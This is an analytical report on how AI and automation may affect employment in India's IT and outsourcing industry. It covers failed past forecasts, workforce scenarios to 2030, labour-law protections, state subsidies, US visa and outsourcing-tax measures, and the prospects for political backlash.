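The last wave of predictions about automation in Indian IT concerned robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes. In 2016, *Automation Impact* by HfS Research (now HFS) predicted that India's IT and BPO workforce would shrink by 14% by 2021. Its model sorted workers into low, medium and high skill, applied a market growth rate to each group, and estimated how many jobs RPA would remove and when. It forecast that India would lose 640,000 low-skilled jobs and gain 160,000 others. The total would drop from 3.39 million in 2015 to 2.91 million, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Low on manpower*.

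A year later the firm predicted a fall of about 10% by 2022. HfS Research's *Automation to impact 750,000 low skilled Indian jobs* assumes, among other things, that 30% of the affected workers would retrain for better jobs, and says natural attrition would cover the losses. domain-b's *Automation to take away 7 lakh low-skilled IT jobs by 2022* (2017) puts the net loss at about 320,000 jobs. But the largest suppliers alone added a record 270,000 people in the year to March 2022 (Crisil Ratings, 2022).

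Nasscom's *Jobs and Skills* (2017), a presentation meant to calm fears of mass layoffs, erred in the other direction, forecasting 6.5–7 million workers and about $350 billion of revenue by FY25.

| Forecast | Predicted workforce | Outcome on Nasscom's count |
|---|---|---|
| HfS Research, 2016, for 2021 | 2.91m | About 4.5m |
| HfS Research, 2017, for 2022 | About 10% lower | About 5m, well over a quarter higher |
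| Nasscom, 2017, for FY25 | 6.5–7m | 5.8m |

Nasscom's error is more instructive because Nasscom forecast both revenue and jobs. Its forecasts implied revenue of about $51,900 per worker in FY25, close to the actual $51,100, but its revenue forecast was about 18% too high. The real shortfall was probably somewhat larger, since Nasscom later revised the FY25 total upwards and added GCC revenue and staff in its 2024 restatement.

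HfS's forecast was wrong for the same reason. Between FY17 and FY25, revenue grew 8.6% a year and revenue per worker 3.1%. With revenue per worker growing at that rate, employment could have fallen as fast as HfS expected only if revenue had grown about 0.5% a year. HfS overestimated RPA and underestimated how much cloud and digital work clients would order, even before the pandemic added more. HfS itself reported in 2017 that barely half of RPA users were satisfied and that cost savings from job cuts would take four or five years.

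Some of the other warnings can't be checked against what happened. The consultancy McKinsey said in 2017 that half of India's IT workforce risked becoming irrelevant within three years without training, according to Scroll.in's *65% of IT employees not trainable in new technologies*. Najar's *IT layoffs* cites a similar finding by Nasscom and McKinsey that 50–70% of workers' skills would be irrelevant by 2020. These forecasts are hard to judge because nobody had defined "irrelevant" and companies then retrained large numbers of people.

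In 2017 Infosys said automation had "released" 11,000 of its 200,000 employees from repetitive tasks, according to MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI*. Infosys now has more than 330,000 employees. Wipro has made a similar claim, that AI has freed the equivalent of 20,000 people, but we can't infer much about future headcount from that alone.

Today's warnings could still prove right. RPA could copy data between two screens, but it couldn't find a fault in an unfamiliar program, fix it and test the repair. HfS also said that the five years after 2022 would be much harder for workers than the five before. Growth did slow after 2022, though at first for other reasons.

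### Three scenarios to March 2030

The scenarios below start from Nasscom's count of 5.95 million workers in March 2026 and run for four years. They assume that the volume of work and output per worker grow at constant rates. Like Nasscom's count, they include GCC staff, BPM workers and people serving Indian customers.

| Scenario | Volume growth a year | Growth in output per worker | Change in jobs a year | Jobs in March 2030 |
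|---|---|---|---|---|
| New demand wins | 7% | 4% | +2.9% | 6.67m |
| Slow shrinkage | 2% | 4% | –1.9% | 5.51m |
| Rapid agent substitution | 4% | 12% | –7.1% | 4.42m |

**Slow shrinkage** assumes that AI tools save 17.5% of hours, the middle of the range the experiments support, on about two-thirds of the work. That raises output per worker by about 3% a year over four years, and ordinary improvements account for the other 1%. Volume grows only in response to lower prices. If prices fall 12.5% and 40% of the work responds with an elasticity of 1.25, volume rises by about 7%, or nearly 2% a year.

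The early results fit this scenario best. HFS Research's *AI grows, but IT top line still lags* (2026) found that AI work was increasingly replacing traditional outsourcing instead of adding to it. Another sign would be a Nasscom report that the workforce had stopped growing by FY28, with attrition still at 12–13% and few layoffs. The decline need not start right away, because many contracts come up for renewal between 2028 and 2030. If the workforce grows to 6 million by March 2027, it would then have to shrink by 2.8% a year to reach 5.51 million by March 2030.

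The **New demand wins** scenario keeps the same growth in output per worker but raises volume growth to 7%, about BCG's forecast for global market revenue growth. NITI Aayog's finding that India's technology services have consistently outgrown the global market by two to three percentage points offers some support. But the industry would have to add about 170,000 people in the first year, more than the 135,000 it added in FY26, and GCCs and most of the large suppliers have slowed their hiring since then. The scenario would become more plausible if the large suppliers' revenue grew 5% or more in FY28 without acquisitions and their non-AI revenue stopped shrinking.

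The **rapid agent substitution** scenario assumes output per worker rises much faster, by 12% a year. KPMG thinks a GCC could do its present work with 25–35% fewer people within three years, which is equivalent to a 10–15% annual rise. Applying 12% to the whole industry is pessimistic, since coding agents could take over little of what many workers do, though voice agents could replace some BPM staff. Volume grows 4% a year because prices fall further. Employment would then fall 7.1% a year. Attrition probably wouldn't be enough to achieve that, and suppliers would have to dismiss people.

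Several observations would favour this scenario:

- GCCs and suppliers shrink in the same year, which would mean that jobs are disappearing instead of changing employer.
- Clients who have already had an AI discount get another 25–40% off at the next renewal.
- Several large suppliers report severance charges, and not only TCS.
- The cost of running agents falls well below Indian pay, so suppliers stop rationing them.

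The number of people on a contract for the same work would be a better guide than revenue per worker, which the price cuts distort, but suppliers rarely publish that number.

The next table shows how the 2030 total changes with other combinations of the two rates.

| Volume growth a year | Output per worker +2% | +4% | +8% | +12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.95m | 5.51m | 4.73m | 4.09m |
| 4% | 6.43m | 5.95m | 5.12m | 4.42m |
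| 7% | 7.21m | 6.67m | 5.73m | 4.96m |

Past forecasts were wrong mostly because they misjudged growth in demand. This time, growth in output per worker is just as uncertain, because AI models are still improving quickly and the company studies of their effects ended in April 2026. If agents raise output per worker by 12% a year, the industry would have a million fewer jobs even if demand grew by 7% a year.

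For Khosla to be right, productivity would have to grow much faster. If the volume of work grows 4% a year, output per worker would have to rise 85% every year for 90% of the jobs to be gone by March 2030. The developers studied by He and colleagues produced about 46% more in less than a year with unlimited AI, so one year of very large gains is conceivable for people who write code. Four years in a row of even larger gains, for call-centre and hardware staff as well, would be unlike anything researchers have measured.

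The totals also don't show how job losses would differ between GCCs and the rest of the industry, which has about 3.6 million workers. If the slow-shrinkage total is right, employment falls by 7% overall by 2030. The rest of the industry would then lose about 12% of its jobs if GCC employment stays flat, or about 25% if GCCs reach the government's projection of 2.8 million workers.

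## What political effects are likely?

The most visible political reaction so far has come from the United States, where the government has spent 2026 restricting the visas and green cards that offshore suppliers use. In India, the main losers are graduates whom companies never hired, and they have no employer to strike against. Political conflict there is more likely to start over which Indians get the remaining jobs than over AI itself.

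### Why 1% of workers matter

India's technology industry employs about 1% of the country's workers. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap gives 13%, but the 7.5–8 million people it counts are about 1.3% of the workforce, so the figure is probably missing a decimal point. In the same passage, NITI Aayog says the sector employs over 30% of India's white-collar staff. If that is right, India has at most about 26 million white-collar jobs, and no other industry could easily replace the ones in technology.

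In its February 2026 study, NITI Aayog also says technology services make up nearly 7% of GDP. That figure seems to be the industry's $265 billion in revenue divided by a GDP of about $3.9 trillion. An industry's contribution to GDP is its revenue minus the cost of what it buys from other businesses, so the true share is somewhat lower.

Exports matter more to the national government. The Reserve Bank counted $204.7 billion of these exports in the year to March 2025, about half of India's service exports and enough to cover nearly three-quarters of its deficit in goods trade. If AI deflation cuts them by 3% a year and no new work replaces them, India loses about $6 billion in the first year and about $29 billion a year by the fifth. The government could manage the first loss, but the second would put steady pressure on the rupee. A weaker rupee would, however, help the suppliers' margins.

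The effects on cities depend on which jobs disappear. Telangana's government counts more than 900,000 IT workers in the state, nearly all of them in and around Hyderabad, and Bengaluru has more. Hiring by global capability centres (GCCs), which favours experienced and better-paid people, should support the price of flats. Entry-level workers rent shared rooms and hostel beds, so the landlords who let these would lose tenants first if entry-level hiring falls. This is an inference from hiring patterns, since housing figures don't separate IT workers from other tenants.

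Indian engineering colleges offer about 1.5 million undergraduate places a year, and many families borrow to pay private fees in the hope of a job at a company like TCS. Outlook India's June 2026 cover story, *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs*, calls the sector the engine of middle-class aspiration. Even before coding agents existed, 74% of Indian workers in a 2023 Microsoft survey cited by ICRIER feared that AI could replace their jobs. ICRIER suggests that such fears may be partly self-fulfilling because they make employers cautious about hiring.

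### Complaints to the labour ministry

Two unions, Pune-based NITES and KITU, which covers Karnataka, have handled most of the public complaints. After TCS announced its layoffs in July 2025, KITU took a dispute to the Karnataka labour department. The national labour ministry called in TCS over a separate NITES complaint that the company had kept about 600 experienced recruits waiting to start. NITES later alleged that TCS had pushed some 2,500 people in Pune to resign. TCS denied it, and the ministry passed the matter to the Maharashtra government.

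Complaints on graduates' behalf have had mixed results. Infosys kept about 2,000 graduates from the class of 2022 waiting for up to two years. It gave them start dates in the autumn of 2024, after NITES complained to the ministry. A few months later Infosys dismissed more than 300 trainees in Mysuru who had failed its internal tests. NITES complained again, but Karnataka's labour officials found no breach of the law.

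In March 2025 an Indian parliamentary committee reported that the share of graduates finding jobs through the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges, had fallen by about ten percentage points in two years. That fall came before coding agents, so the end of the pandemic boom explains it better than AI does.

In her February 2026 budget speech, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced a standing committee on education and employment in services and asked it to assess what AI will do to jobs and skills, but this commits the government to very little. By November the union NITES wanted more than help with individual cases. According to the Taiwanese news report *防堵AI引爆科技業裁員潮 印度勞工團體促立專法保障* (林, 2026), it asked the government to make companies disclose how many people they lay off because of AI, give fair notice and severance, and provide retraining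 that leads to a job. The union's president, Harpreet Singh Saluja, dismissed online courses as superficial. NITES also wants the government to bring Nasscom, the large employers and workers' representatives together to negotiate.

The central government keeps referring the complaints to the states because state governments enforce labour law at private IT companies. The states also compete to attract these companies, so they are reluctant to confront them.

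### What the new labour codes give an IT engineer

India's four labour codes replaced 29 older laws in November 2025. The Industrial Relations Code, which covers dismissals, protects "workers", including people doing technical and skilled work. It excludes managers, as well as supervisors who earn more than ₹18,000 a month (about $190). That rules out practically every team leader in the industry whose job is mainly supervision.

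Companies have an incentive to describe engineers as managers, but courts look at the work the person did. In 2022 a Chennai labour court rejected TCS's argument that an engineer it had dismissed in 2015 was a manager, and ordered the company to reinstate him. The case arose under the older law, which distinguished managers from other employees in much the same way.

An engineer who counts as a worker and has at least a year's service is entitled to:

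- a month's notice, or pay instead
- 15 days' average pay for each year of service
- 15 days' wages from a reskilling fund, which the employer pays for.

The illustrative mid-level engineer, who costs a supplier $20,000 a year, would be legally owed at most about $10,800 in severance after ten years' service. The actual amount would be lower because the $20,000 includes office costs and benefits. A junior on $8,000 with two years' service would get about $1,700. TCS, the largest supplier, took a severance charge of roughly $21,600 a head, so it seems to have paid well above the legal minimum.

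The code also requires factories, mines and plantations with 300 or more workers to get the government's permission before a layoff. A software company only has to notify the government, and it doesn't have to say whether AI was the reason. NITES wants to close this gap.

**Resignations are the larger gap in protection.** Workers who resign, or whose fixed-term contracts run out, are owed none of these payments, which is why unions argue so much over whether departures were voluntary. Enforcement is another weakness. Business Today's *One meeting, and it was over* (2026) reports employees' allegations that a company dismissed 150 people in India overnight without severance, then took down its local LinkedIn page. If they were workers under the code, the law already protected them, but it is hard to collect from an employer that is leaving the country.

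Unions are also too small to bargain for better terms. A union needs 51% of an employer's workers as members to become the sole negotiator, and IT unions are far below that share at the large suppliers. Union bargaining also doesn't cover graduates who never received a job offer.

### Training and subsidies

The main proposal in NITI Aayog's roadmap is an India AI Talent Mission. It would teach AI at every level from school to university, try to attract skilled people to India, and retrain the existing workforce on a large scale. Two supporting projects would provide open data and shared computing power. Many ministries now run their own separate training schemes, according to the roadmap.

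NITI Aayog advises the government and doesn't fund programmes, so a ministry would have to adopt the plan. Its February 2026 study still recommended a talent mission, months after the jobs roadmap first proposed one.

The money so far has come through an older programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. Computing power got the largest share, at about 44%, and skills got ₹883 crore, or 8.5%. The skills money comes to about $15 for each person in the technology industry, and most of it is meant for students and college laboratories, so a maintenance engineer in Chennai with ten years' experience would get little of it.

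That leaves retraining to employers, and only 4% of the firms that ICRIER surveyed had trained more than half their staff in AI skills. The firms blamed cost, a shortage of good trainers and their lack of readiness. They were also unsure what to teach, and 68% named prompt engineering and generative AI as the skills most in demand, about twice the share that named data analytics. People can learn to write prompts in a few weeks, so a course in prompting won't protect a career for long. Employers may also hold back on training because a GCC can hire away the people they train.

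State governments are subsidizing companies to attract jobs. In April 2025 Andhra Pradesh leased TCS about 21 acres in Visakhapatnam for 99 paise, roughly one US cent, in return for a promise of 12,000 jobs. Three months later TCS announced it would lay off about the same number of people across the company. Karnataka's policy for global capability centres (GCCs) aims for 350,000 new jobs by 2029. Tamil Nadu covers part of the salary for new GCC jobs that pay more than ₹1 lakh a month (about $1,040): 30% in the first year, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The subsidy for a job at that threshold totals about $7,500 over the three years.

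The large suppliers start most new graduates at around ₹3.5 lakh a year, less than a third of Tamil Nadu's threshold. The state is therefore subsidising the experienced engineers whom GCCs already want, and doing nothing for the new graduates who are losing out. The 2026 national budget similarly raised the size limit for a scheme that lets IT companies avoid tax disputes by declaring a fixed profit margin, a change that mainly helps foreign companies running their own centres.

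### Visas, green cards and a tax on outsourcing

India's largest political risk is its reliance on US buyers, and it can do little about it. The United States buys almost 60% of India's technology service exports according to NITI Aayog, or 52.9% according to the Reserve Bank's survey. Applied to the Reserve Bank's export total, those shares come to $108–123 billion a year.

Courts have repeatedly ruled against the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas this year. In June a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). President Trump extended the fee for another year anyway, Jacob reported in September (*Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another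 year*, 2026). On 30 September a second judge, in California, blocked it (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026).

The California ruling may not protect the suppliers for long. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* explains that the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations, which a government can fix by starting again and following them. The Department of Homeland Security had already begun. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published for comment in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year if employers still filled all 85,000 places, but it would raise far less because most suppliers would stop applying.

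Offshore IT suppliers are already getting fewer US visas. According to an analysis cited in *Trump targets Indian IT giants* (Raj, 2026), approvals for six large IT services companies fell by about 40% in a year, to 11,041 by March 2026. The lottery for new visas now also favours higher-paid jobs, which puts suppliers at a disadvantage.

On 8 October the Department of Labor suspended eight companies from the programme through which employers sponsor foreign staff for green cards: Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL, Capgemini, Microsoft and Adobe (The Pioneer's *Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro & HCL among IT firms suspended*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance called companies that use such visas "visa mills". No court has established the allegations. TCS said it had filed only single-digit numbers of these applications in the past two years, and that it would hire 15,000 more people in the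 United States over five years (Hindustan Times' *TCS says will hire 15,000 people in US*, 2026). That is 3,000 a year, or 0.5% of its staff. Days later the administration also moved to make H-1B extensions harder to get, according to INDIA New England News' *Trump Administration Moves to End H-1B Extension Protections* (2026).

None of these measures taxes work done in India, so the industry is more worried about a Senate bill. Senator Bernie Moreno's HIRE Act, introduced in September 2025, would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign suppliers for work that benefits American consumers, and would stop clients deducting those payments from their taxable profit. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In October an Indian think tank, GTRI, was still advising India to prepare for limits on outsourcing (Deccan Chronicle's *US Move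 Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026)).

| US measure | Latest step | Likely effect on jobs in India |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas | Two judges have ruled against it | Small gain, as work moves from client offices to India |
| $103,265 fee on capped petitions | Proposed in August, comment period over | Similar gain |
| Lottery that favours higher pay | In use for visas starting from October 2026 | Small gain |
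| Green card suspension | Announced on 8 October | Close to none, though a posting abroad becomes less attractive |
| 25% tax on outsourcing payments | Bill lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Loss, possibly large |

American critics of the visa measures also warn that they could push work offshore. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told an interviewer, "You can either onshore the talent or offshore the work" (Prokerala's *H-1B fee may drive American jobs abroad* (2026)). Dhruvaraj (2026), in *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore*, also expects American companies to compete harder for engineers in India. Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL, agrees that more advanced work could move to India, but warns that AI may weaken the link between growth and employment, according to Free Press Journal's *Fewer Indian Workers In The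 US, More American Tech Moving To India* (2026).

### Does AI strengthen the case against offshoring?

Vance says that H-1B workers earn about $20,000 a year less than Americans in comparable jobs, and that the gap is $48,000 for those who come through outsourcing companies (Prokerala's *Vance targets foreign IT outsourcing firms* (2026)). These are his own figures for people working in the United States. His argument about wages differs from the argument against work done in India, which is that it takes jobs Americans would otherwise have.

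AI weakens the economic argument that bringing offshore work home creates American jobs. A bank that brings its software maintenance home can now give it to existing staff with coding agents, so the move creates fewer new American jobs than it would have in 2015.

Senators who want to tax outsourcing are likely to cite falling IT employment in the US, but the evidence of job losses is mixed. Kumar (2026), in *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015*, reports that information technology employment fell to 2.74 million in September, down 120,000 in a year. That total appears to cover the official "information" sector, which includes film studios, newspapers and telephone companies but excludes programmers at banks. By Bessen's count, the number of software developers rose by more than 400,000 between late 2022 and February 2026.

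AI also makes a ban or tax cheaper for American companies, and this could matter more than the argument about jobs. In the earlier comparison, a client's own $80-an-hour engineer was cheaper than a $25 offshore team only on jobs of less than about 29 hours, because explaining and checking offshore work cost the client $1,600 in staff time. Under the HIRE Act the client would pay $31.25 for each offshore hour and couldn't deduct it. With a 21% corporate tax rate, that is equivalent to an ordinary expense of about $40 an hour, and the break-even rises to 40 hours:

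$1,600 ÷ ($80 − $40) = 40 hours

Most substantial projects would still go offshore. But each improvement in the tools pushes more jobs under the 40-hour line, and a company with little to lose from a tax has less reason to lobby against it. Large American companies have been the Indian industry's most useful allies in Washington. If AI keeps reducing their need for offshore labour, that support is likely to fade, so on balance AI strengthens the political case against offshoring, although it weakens the economic case against it.

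### Visible backlash or quiet loss

India has had a backlash against computers before. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap describes strikes over computerisation, when typists and filing clerks feared losing their jobs. Bank unions won limits on computers in the 1980s. Those clerks had permanent jobs and strong unions, and most worked for the government.

Youth unemployment can also cause a political crisis. In January 2022 candidates for railway jobs in Bihar burned train carriages over a change to the recruitment exam, and that June protests against shorter army contracts spread across several states. In both cases the government was the recruiter and had made a single decision that protesters could demand it reverse. When IT hiring shrinks, a college that used to get 200 offers might get 120 without any government decision to reverse.

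Reduced hiring will probably eliminate many more jobs than layoffs. On the earlier estimate, a decline of 3.15% a year would mean about 310,000 fewer people joining the industry from outside each year. TCS's layoffs, the most controversial in the industry's history, involved 12,000. Growth in other industries would help keep the reduced hiring from attracting attention. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) points to manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and renewable energy, but also notes that families attach a stigma to field and manual jobs.

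The loss of IT jobs could lead to open political conflict over local hiring. In July 2024 the Karnataka cabinet approved a bill reserving 50% of management jobs and 70% of other jobs in private companies for local people. The state shelved it within days after companies objected, and a minister in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh invited them to move there. A court struck down a similar law in Haryana in 2023. The demand for local hiring has not gone away. *Who gets hired in Bengaluru's IT sector?* (Attar, Chandrashekar and Raju) describes a campaign by Karnataka Rakshana Vedike, a group that defends the interests of Kannada speakers, to make technology companies account for how many local people they employ.

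A local-hiring quota costs a state government nothing up front, and blaming outsiders is simpler than explaining how contract prices affect jobs. Protesters can also fairly question any company that took cheap land in return for jobs. The threat of companies leaving has been enough to stop such bills so far, but it would be less convincing if companies were hiring few people anywhere.

A backlash is more likely towards the end of the decade, when elections will coincide with the renewal of many large contracts. Karnataka must hold a state election by May 2028, Telangana by the end of that year, and India a national election by mid-2029. A national law restricting AI looks very unlikely because the government has committed so much to the technology. A disclosure rule of the kind NITES wants is more plausible because it would cost companies little.

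Disputes over dismissals would point to a political backlash, while disputes over delayed start dates would suggest a gradual decline in entry-level hiring. The clearest sign of a backlash would be a state passing a quota bill and keeping it after companies threaten to leave. The best early measure of a gradual decline may be the number of empty computer science places at private engineering colleges, because families will stop paying for the degree a year or two before the decline appears in employment figures.
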